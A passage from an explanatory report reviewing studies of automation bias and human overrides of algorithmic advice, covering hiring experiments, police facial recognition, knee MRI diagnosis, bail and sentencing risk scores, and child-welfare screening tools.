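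The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it matches one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed her 12.3 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent when she had a typical Dutch name.

This is weak evidence about algorithms. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and most of it came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores (12.9 against 6.2 percent). With an algorithm's score, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent. The pattern reversed among the civil servants, who were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but accept that some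 may have given answers they considered socially acceptable. They also discuss experiments by Green and Chen that support selective adherence more directly. Laypeople predicting whether defendants would reoffend followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

Overriding the score was not necessarily good judgment, either. The teachers were fictional, so the task had no right answer, and ignoring a score that is right 95 percent of the time could well be a mistake. Participants also made only one decision, and they saw the conflicting evidence side by side. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that officials may defer more after long experience with a system that performs well.

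### The European Commission's experiment

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test, in which following the advice would have been profitable. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants spent five minutes adding up numbers. They also played a game in which they received money, invested it at a profit and chose how much to pay back.

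The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "fair" kind used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair model's advice and 477 had the generic model's. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at the sums, or how much that applicant had paid back. The researchers told everyone with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

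The professionals followed the two models at the same low rate. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-rated one only about 55 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. The models' reported accuracy may be somewhat inflated, since the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants.

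Despite this neglect, the generic model's bias affected who got chosen. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians. Advice that only slightly influences each choice can still shift the outcome for a whole group if it always pushes in the same direction.

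Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more when it agreed with them. Their statistics support this only in part. The professionals favoured the types of applicant they had said they preferred, but they did so to the same extent with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people's biases persist despite algorithmic advice than it is of selective adherence.

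### Résumé screening with a biased recommender

A University of Washington experiment found much closer agreement with the AI. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited participants online and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates had work histories of similar quality; two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included that person.

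Participants who saw no AI recommendations for a high-status job chose more White than non-White candidates 49 percent of the time. The figure rose to 90 percent when the simulated AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only the non-White candidates. When the researchers tested a milder bias, based on the behaviour of actual language models, participants favoured White candidates about as often as the AI did. Previous hiring experience did not significantly change the results.

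Many participants misjudged how much the AI influenced them. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor made markedly different choices when the recommendations were heavily biased.

However, the experiment could not show whether people ignore clear evidence that an AI is wrong. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants who used the recommendation to break a tie did not harm the employer in any single decision. As with the Dutch benefits model, the bias is visible only across many decisions.

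### Facial recognition in London

Police officers can check a facial recognition match by comparing the photographs themselves. In the Metropolitan Police's trials, cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and officers looked at both photographs before deciding whether to stop the person. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the six trials that researchers observed. In the first two, officers accepted all five matches they were able to act on, and all five were wrong. They first rejected a match midway through the third trial.

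Over the six trials, officers rejected 16 of 42 matches and tried to stop the people identified in the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist. So at best the officers rejected 16 of 30 false matches.

Nobody checked the identities of those 16 people, so some of the rejections may have been mistakes. In one case, officers in the control van were beginning to conclude that a match was wrong because of an apparent difference in age. A colleague had already gone out to stop the man, who turned out to be the wanted person.

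The officers' screening probably helped anyway, because the system was so inaccurate. If all 16 rejections were right, 30 of the 38 matches with known outcomes were false. At that error rate, reviewers reduce total errors even if they are three times as likely to reject a correct match as a false one.

South East Londoner reports that the system's rate of false alerts fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that police counted 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025, eight of them involving Black people, and made no stop in four of the ten cases. If officers catch 40 percent of false alerts and 0.56 percent of alerts are false, review adds more errors than it removes once officers reject more than about one in 440 correct alerts. The police might reasonably accept more missed suspects to avoid stopping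 innocent people, but they would need to know how many correct alerts officers reject to judge that trade-off.

Officers' checks on the street can fail too. South East Londoner describes how officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match. They demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents.

### Forty clinicians and 200 knees

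Some of the best results for human review come from a trial that critics cite as evidence against it. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments on MRI scans of the knee, and AI assistance greatly reduced the total number of errors. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance, and treats this as a failure of Article 14's provision on automation bias. The percentage is correct, but Bauer doesn't mention the reduction in total errors.

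Each clinician read the same 200 scans twice, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without, with a 14-day break between. Average accuracy rose from 87.2 percent without the AI to 96.4 percent with it. Across 8,000 assisted readings, there were 833 cases in which the AI corrected a clinician's mistake and 132 in which it misled a clinician who had previously been right. Those 132 cases make up 45.5 percent of the 290 errors that remained. The share is so high partly because the AI eliminated so many other errors.

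The trial's results also provide values for the break-even condition. The AI's diagnosis was wrong in about 9.1 percent of the assisted readings. Clinicians reached the right diagnosis in about 67 percent of those readings (*h*) and a wrong one in about 0.7 percent of the readings where the AI was right (*f*).

| Who made the diagnosis | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 12.8% |
| AI alone | 9.1% |
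| Clinicians with AI | 3.6% |

The clinicians and the AI together therefore did better than either alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues' review found to be unusual in decision tasks. The gains were largest for clinicians without training in sports medicine, whose accuracy rose from 79.0 to 95.5 percent. The sports medicine specialists started at 96.5 percent and gained less than two points.

Clinicians took an average of 9.4 seconds per scan with the AI. That is less than the 12 seconds Wagner's border guard has for each traveller, but the clinicians were looking at the evidence itself and knew how to read it.

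The trial was a laboratory exercise, and the researchers had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes beforehand, so results might be worse in a busy clinic. The clinicians were also unaware of the harm the AI did cause. All 20 interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them.

### Why the findings conflict

These experiments differ in what reviewers could use to check the advice, which probably explains much of the disagreement between them.

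| Setting | What reviewers could check the advice against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch school board | A written assessment that contradicted the score | About nine in ten did not follow the score |
| Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany | A few facts about each applicant | Good advice had little influence, but its bias still spread |
| Résumé screening in the US | Résumés of similar quality | Choices moved with the AI's racial preferences |
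| London police | Two photographs | Officers caught at best about half of the false matches |
| Knee scans | The scan and the patient's history | Clinicians corrected about two-thirds of the AI's errors |

Reviewers corrected most errors where they had direct evidence and the training to interpret it. Where the candidates were about equally good, reviewers had little reason to disagree with the AI and adopted its bias. The European professionals trusted their own reading of age, income and an interview score more than a model trained on the results, even though these facts are poor predictors of how many sums someone can do in five minutes.

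The studies also measure different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust an algorithm more than human experts, which is a different question from whether they trust it too much. The two hiring experiments measured changes in the treatment of groups, and the knee trial compared each diagnosis with the correct one. A reviewer could do well on one measure and badly on another.

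None of the experiments followed people through months of ordinary work, when boredom and deadlines might matter more. Records of how judges and child welfare caseworkers depart from risk scores can provide some of the missing evidence.

### Do explanations, warnings and training help?

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total and found that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate, even though a reviewer who knows the algorithm's reasons should be able to spot bad ones. Very technical or very simple explanations can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI.

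In the Commission's experiment, the professionals could see how the AI had graded each characteristic, including a better grade for being male, but they followed the generic model as often as the fair one. Every professional who had AI advice also saw an explanation of it, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without one.

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a medical study by Jabbour and co-authors in which clinicians in 13 US states assessed nine descriptions of hospital patients, some with advice from systematically biased AI models. The biased advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference between these two drops could be due to chance.

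Warnings have a similarly poor record. The Commission's researchers explicitly warned professionals about the generic model, and the clinicians in the knee trial were told not to rely completely on the AI, particularly when its reported confidence was low. The AI still misled the clinicians 132 times. This is a bad sign for providers that hope to satisfy the AI Act by making overseers "aware" of automation bias. However, without an unwarned group for comparison, nobody can tell how many errors the warnings prevented.

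The evidence on training is weak. In the University of Washington experiment, some participants took an implicit association test before they screened résumés. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test first seemed to make participants up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

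Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting users to verify outputs, because greater effort at verification reduced users' acceptance of wrong advice. Verification takes time, which agencies usually hope to save. Another approach is to withhold the algorithm's advice where it is most likely to mislead. The researchers in the knee trial identified a range of uncertain AI outputs that misled clinicians more often than they helped. They estimated from their existing data that hiding these outputs would cut automation bias by 41.7 percent, but did not test this on clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) studied the same idea as a way to protect groups of patients for whom a model's predictions are less accurate.

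In interviews, the professionals in the Commission's experiment said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) accordingly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data would at least show reviewers which of their overrides were mistakes. Feedback about the algorithm alone may achieve less. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi in which laypeople predicted reoffending with an algorithm's help. The algorithm's advice did not significantly change their decisions, even when they received feedback that it was highly accurate or when they had an incentive to predict correctly.

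## Do judges' overrides of risk scores improve decisions?

American judges who see a risk score when setting bail or sentencing can nearly always depart from the accompanying recommendation, and court records show when they do.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to depart from a risk score. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The man could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can find out whether he would have missed his court date or committed another crime if he had been released.

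Pretrial misconduct usually means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime, and researchers can observe it only among defendants who were released. They call this the selective labels problem. If a judge jails someone whom the algorithm would have released, there is no outcome with which to compare the two decisions. Looking only at released defendants doesn't solve this, because judges choose whom to release partly based on things researchers can't see. For example, if judges correctly spot and jail the most dangerous people in every risk category, the people left will make each category look safer than it is, which makes the algorithm look better than it is.

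The missing outcomes also affect how judges behave, because a judge can be proved wrong for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but not for jailing someone harmless.

Overrides are also hard to evaluate because judges may have aims other than predicting misconduct. A 19-year-old often gets a high score because young people reoffend more. A judge who gives him a lighter sentence because he is immature may agree entirely with the prediction. A researcher who counts the lighter sentence as an error assumes that only prediction matters.

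Many courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty. Defendants arrested at about the same time go to strict or lenient judges more or less by chance, so the judges get similar mixes of people. A lenient judge's records therefore help fill in the missing outcomes, because they show what happened to released defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed.

Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct in 12 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 13 percent. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100 percent gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14 percent for the whole group, including the people most judges jail. The estimate assumes that the trend stays linear, which is a safer assumption if some judges already release nearly everyone. This method doesn't account for judges' aims other than preventing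 misconduct.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this approach to study bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for characteristics such as age and prior arrests, and gives judges two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for new crime, about 16 percent of cases, and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins.

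Judges departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 18 percent of cases. Twelve percent of the people it would have released stayed in jail, and 54 percent of those it would have detained went free. These figures count defendants who could not pay their bail as detained.

Some of these departures only show that a judge is stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers. To exclude this difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, a judge might release 80 of 100 defendants, 14 of whom commit misconduct. If 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's choices led to three extra cases. A judge who jails more people than the algorithm recommends, but ranks defendants exactly as it does, performs the same as the algorithm in this comparison.

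By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, so they failed the break-even condition. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year across the city. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The results also imply that judges were not jailing the riskiest people. Out of every 1,000 defendants, about 830 went free, and about 132 of them (16 percent) committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 147 would have done so if the city had released all 1,000. So the 170 people in jail would have added only about 15 cases, a rate of roughly 9 percent. The margin of error on the 9 percent is wide, but if judges were good at spotting dangerous defendants, the rate should be higher among the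 people in jail than among those who went free.

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm, but with a standard error of 6.1 percentage points, that share could be close to zero or as high as about a fifth. The finding that most judges did worse is much firmer. It held when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society. In a more cautious version of the analysis, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse.

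The setting gave judges little chance to get information the algorithm lacked. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant appearing by video from jail. Judges who questioned defendants and heard proper arguments from lawyers might do better.

### What set the better judges apart

To compare judges who beat the algorithm with those who did not, Angelova and colleagues put every judge with more than a 10 percent chance of beating it into a "high-skill" group. This cut-off is low, so the group probably includes some judges who did not beat the algorithm.

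The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores, ages and criminal records. Experience, gender, race and party did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm leaves out. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely than the better judges to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict it. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding whether to require money bail, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant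 could afford.

The weaker judges also reacted more to unrelated news. Angelova and colleagues found that after a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

The two groups also imposed different conditions. The weaker judges required money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. Bail makes release depend partly on a defendant's savings, which may have little to do with danger. The better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. If treatment prevents some misconduct, part of their advantage may come from helping defendants and not from predicting their behaviour. Angelova and colleagues measure the combined effect of release decisions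 and conditions, so an agency that wants to copy the better judges should look at both.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Bail judges in that city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, but sentencing judges also weigh blame, punishment and the chance of reform. *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling that allowed risk scores at sentencing, relied on judges' freedom to weigh these other factors. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how Virginia judges used that freedom.

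Virginia wanted to free up prison beds by keeping the least risky quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. In July 2002, courts across the state began using a score that predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years. The score was used for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who would otherwise face jail or prison. If the score was low enough, the judge's cover sheet had a box ticked to recommend an alternative, such as probation or a shorter jail term.

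Recommending an alternative to incarceration had some influence on sentencing. In the 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's article, people who only just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people who only just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative got one. Overall, Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety.

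Leniency towards young defendants explains part of this. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by 4 points. Their sentences would have become 53 percent longer relative to those of older defendants, but the actual increase was 12 percent.

Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so a judge who is lenient with young defendants gives up much of the risk score's value for preventing crime. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac therefore suspect that earlier research overstated how often judges mispredict, since some apparent errors may be deliberate leniency.

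Judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentences. The gap grew in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because of this uneven leniency and partly because Black defendants already had higher scores.

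Following the algorithm strictly would not have removed these problems. The 2024 article's simulations suggest that it would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. According to the 2019 version, racial gaps might have grown slightly. Prosecutors also contributed to the departures from the algorithm, since nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, in which prosecutors help settle the sentence before a judge approves it.

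*Judging Risk*, a study of sentencing data and judges' attitudes in Virginia, found that judges' use of risk assessment varied widely and that their opinions of it were divided.

### Kentucky's recommendation to release

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law meant to reduce the jail population required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. It also made release without money bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, about 90 percent of cases. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a report for the American Constitution Society, calculated that full compliance would have raised these defendants' release rate by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its level before the reform.

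The law had more effect on how people got out of jail than on how many got out. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Many of these people would presumably have paid bail otherwise. They and their families kept their money, but the number of people in jail fell only slightly.

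The median judge overruled the default in about two-thirds of low- and moderate-risk cases. Doing so took almost no effort, since a court officer described the case over the phone and the judge only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

The law did make judges more lenient at first, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines why. Before June 2011, Kentucky's officers already calculated risk levels, and judges had access to them. The law left the calculation unchanged and added a recommendation. If judges cared only about the information in a score, the recommendation should have made no difference to those who already used the scores. But for cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, it increased decisions to require no money bail by 30 to 40 percent.

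That estimate allows for the fact that some judges probably ignored the risk levels until the law made them compulsory. As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low risk, yet the share of decisions requiring no money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. Kentucky's judges are elected, and voters may punish a judge who frees someone who then commits a violent crime. If the judge followed an official recommendation, the legislature that wrote it takes some of the blame. The explanation fits the data, but a judge who simply wanted to respect the legislature's wishes would have behaved the same way.

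Other evidence supports the idea that judges use recommendations as protection. Virginia's second tool, for sex offenders, could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet these offenders' sentences fell on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover for leniency. Fear of voters can also push judges to follow harsh recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behaviour soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates changed little.

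So a judge may agree with the algorithm to avoid blame rather than because they trust it. This makes override rates even harder to interpret, because the same judge might treat the same score differently in an election year.

The Kentucky recommendation also created a racial gap in bail decisions. According to the 2024 version of Albright's paper, judges had beforehand been about equally likely to require no money bail from Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores. The recommendation raised that likelihood by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, including when their scores were identical.

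Most of this gap came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants tended to follow the recommendation less often, for defendants of both races. When Albright compared defendants who had the same judge, about three-quarters of the gap disappeared, and what remained could be due to chance. A state can therefore end up with unequal treatment even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike, and reviewing a single judge's overrides would not reveal it.

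### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The studies so far had to infer what would have happened under other arrangements, but in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a score. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that scores defendants on their age and criminal history. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 of the trial's cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

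Random assignment lets researchers compare judges' errors despite the missing outcomes. A judge can make two kinds of error, releasing someone who commits misconduct or requiring cash bail from someone who would not have. The second kind can't be observed in any single case. But when cases are randomly assigned to be decided with or without the score, both groups contain, on average, the same share of people who would behave well if released. If judges who see the score release ten more of these people per 1,000 cases, they must also require cash bail needlessly from ten fewer. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in total errors without knowing the total in either group.

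Seeing the score did not significantly change the error rate. The judges agreed with the tool somewhat more often when they saw its recommendation, but they required cash bail about as often as before.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and tool disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

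The tool was harsher than the judges. In about 70 percent of the disagreements, it recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have done on its own. The tool alone decided no cases in the study, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. The range was narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have made significantly more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It would have required cash bail from too many people who would have caused no trouble.

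This need not contradict the mid-Atlantic results, because the two studies compare different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested whether judges or the algorithm ranked defendants better by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which also depend on where officials set the line between release and bail. Most defendants do not commit misconduct, so a strict line produces many needless bail conditions even if the ranking is good. The Dane County judges may have improved on the tool mainly by being more lenient, and the county could perhaps have achieved the same result by moving the line.

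The judges' overrides still have value. Going home without paying bail helps a defendant whether the judge has corrected a poor prediction or a badly chosen threshold. But if the threshold is the problem, changing it once would help every defendant, not only the one whose case a judge overrides.

The trial is weaker evidence about judges in general. Ben-Michael and colleagues refer to the decision-maker as "the judge" and report overall results for one county. If only a few people made most of the decisions, the results may reflect those people as much as the score. An average near zero could also result from one judge using the score well and another using it badly.

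### Do overrides add bias or correct errors?

Critics of judicial discretion argue that overrides mostly reintroduce the human bias that algorithms were meant to remove. The best evidence for this comes from the mid-Atlantic city, where the law gives bail judges a single aim. Most judges there pursued it less accurately than the algorithm, and the less accurate judges said they paid more attention to race. The uneven leniency in Virginia also fits the criticism.

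But overrides can reduce bias as well as add it, because the algorithm can itself be biased. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* used New York City data to examine a sophisticated model that did not take race as an input. The model still recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm did, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

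The criticism is weakest where it assumes that prediction is the only legitimate aim. In Virginia, some of the apparent poor prediction reflects a choice to punish young people less, and a legislature that objects to that choice can change the sentencing law. Stevenson and Doleac expect that judges setting bail are also reluctant to jail young people, regardless of the law. Angelova and colleagues tested for this by comparing judges with the algorithm within groups of defendants defined by age, race, education or seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm, so leniency towards the young can't explain most of the result. But the test can't account for leniency based on traits it didn't include, so a judge who makes exceptions for single parents would still look like a poor predictor.

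Judges also differ widely around this poor average. The weaker group raised the misconduct rate by 3.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, while the better group lowered it by 1.5. A ban on overrides would prevent the first group's mistakes but also the second group's improvements. These differences persist over time. If a judge's early cases suggested a misconduct rate one point worse than the algorithm's, the same judge's later cases were on average about 0.7 points worse.

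Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to determine how well any individual judge performs, even with more than three years of data and about 600 cases per judge. This imprecision would make it hard to let only the better judges override the algorithm.

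## Where has human review improved on the algorithm?

The strongest evidence that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes comes from child protection. Workers who decide whether to investigate a family know what a caller has just alleged, while their algorithms rely mainly on past records.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses hundreds of pieces of data into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 for each report about a child. Before the county introduced it in August 2016, hotline workers could already look up a family's past reports, arrests and use of public services, but they had little guidance on how to weigh this information. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, and workers decide whether to investigate the others.

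The first version made two predictions for each child: how likely officials were to remove the child from home, and how likely someone was to report the child again. Workers saw the highest score across both predictions and all the children in the report. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen labeled an investigation "mandatory", but workers could decide against one with a supervisor's approval. The county later dropped the prediction of new reports. Its Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that a high score could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse or neglect.

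For a time, a software fault made some database searches return zeros, so a parent with several arrests could appear to have none. Most of the resulting scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) works out what the tool should have shown and compares this with workers' decisions up to December 2017.

Workers coped well with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The extra investigations were often justified, since after visiting the families, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

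Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They chose not to investigate 43 percent of the reports that the tool flagged as mandatory by mistake, compared with 34 percent of all the reports it flagged as mandatory.

That difference is modest compared with what review needs to break even. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct, which here means workers must correctly override at least 17 percent of flagged reports. If they catch 43 percent of mistaken flags, about 40 percent of all flags would have to be mistaken, which seems unlikely when most scores were nearly right. However, this calculation assumes that every correct flag deserved an investigation, and the county never intended to investigate them all. For example, a caller may describe nothing that legally counts as abuse, or an investigator may have visited the family a month earlier.

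The workers paid attention to the tool. Among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, the share they investigated rose from 58 percent before the tool to 71 percent afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 percent. They also made up for many of the wrong scores, though they may not have noticed the errors, because they could still see a family's worrying history in the correct records. The fault itself remained. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered it if the tool had also displayed the data behind each score.

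Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) repeated the research with more robust statistical methods. They found a slight automation bias where workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool, but workers still overrode it appropriately in most cases. All this evidence comes from the tool's first months, when staff had experience making these decisions without a score. Staff who join later and have always had a score may be less able to decide without one.

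### Who narrowed the racial gap?

Allegheny County's workers also seem to have reduced a racial gap that the tool would have produced on its own. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) reported this in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The county then sent them updated data, and they redid the calculations in an *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which gives these investigation rates:

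| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Workers appear to have achieved this partly by discounting old records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by one of the researchers, describes a worker who checked a parent's criminal record only for signs of drug abuse. The worker thought a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant to the family's present situation.

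The bottom row of the table assumes that the county would have investigated every child in the tool's high-risk category, 58 percent of the total. Workers investigated fewer children than that, so the two rows differ in how many children were investigated as well as in who decided. But the number investigated can't explain the whole difference, because the gap would still have been 11.7 points if the county had investigated only the 26 percent of children with a mandatory flag.

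The new data also reversed the comparison of accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it. In the extended analysis, it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is better. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because workers are deciding whether a particular allegation needs a visit, not predicting removals.

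In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom helped develop the tool, object that the comparison with the tool alone is "purely theoretical", since nobody designed it to work without people. They compared workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. The tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11, and the gap in removals from home by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. The fall is larger than in the table, which covers a shorter period, counts children instead of reports and makes no adjustment for other changes.

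The two findings are compatible, because the tool may have narrowed a gap in workers' decisions while workers prevented the larger gap that the tool alone would have caused. But Rittenhouse and colleagues found the reduction mostly among high-risk reports, where investigation was the default and workers needed approval to decide against it. Some of the gain in fairness therefore seems to have come from limiting workers' discretion.

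### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies compare risk scores with officials' decisions, which may themselves be wrong. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records to test whether children came to less harm. Their trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning. They read out each new allegation and looked up the family's history. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the software then showed them a score from 1 to 20 that used past records to predict the risk of removal from home. The team discussed each report until everyone agreed on what to do. Nobody had to use the tool, but teams noted the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions for which they could see one.

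Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the tool, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment narrowly met that cutoff, at 4.6 percent. The number of children removed from home did not change significantly, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change.

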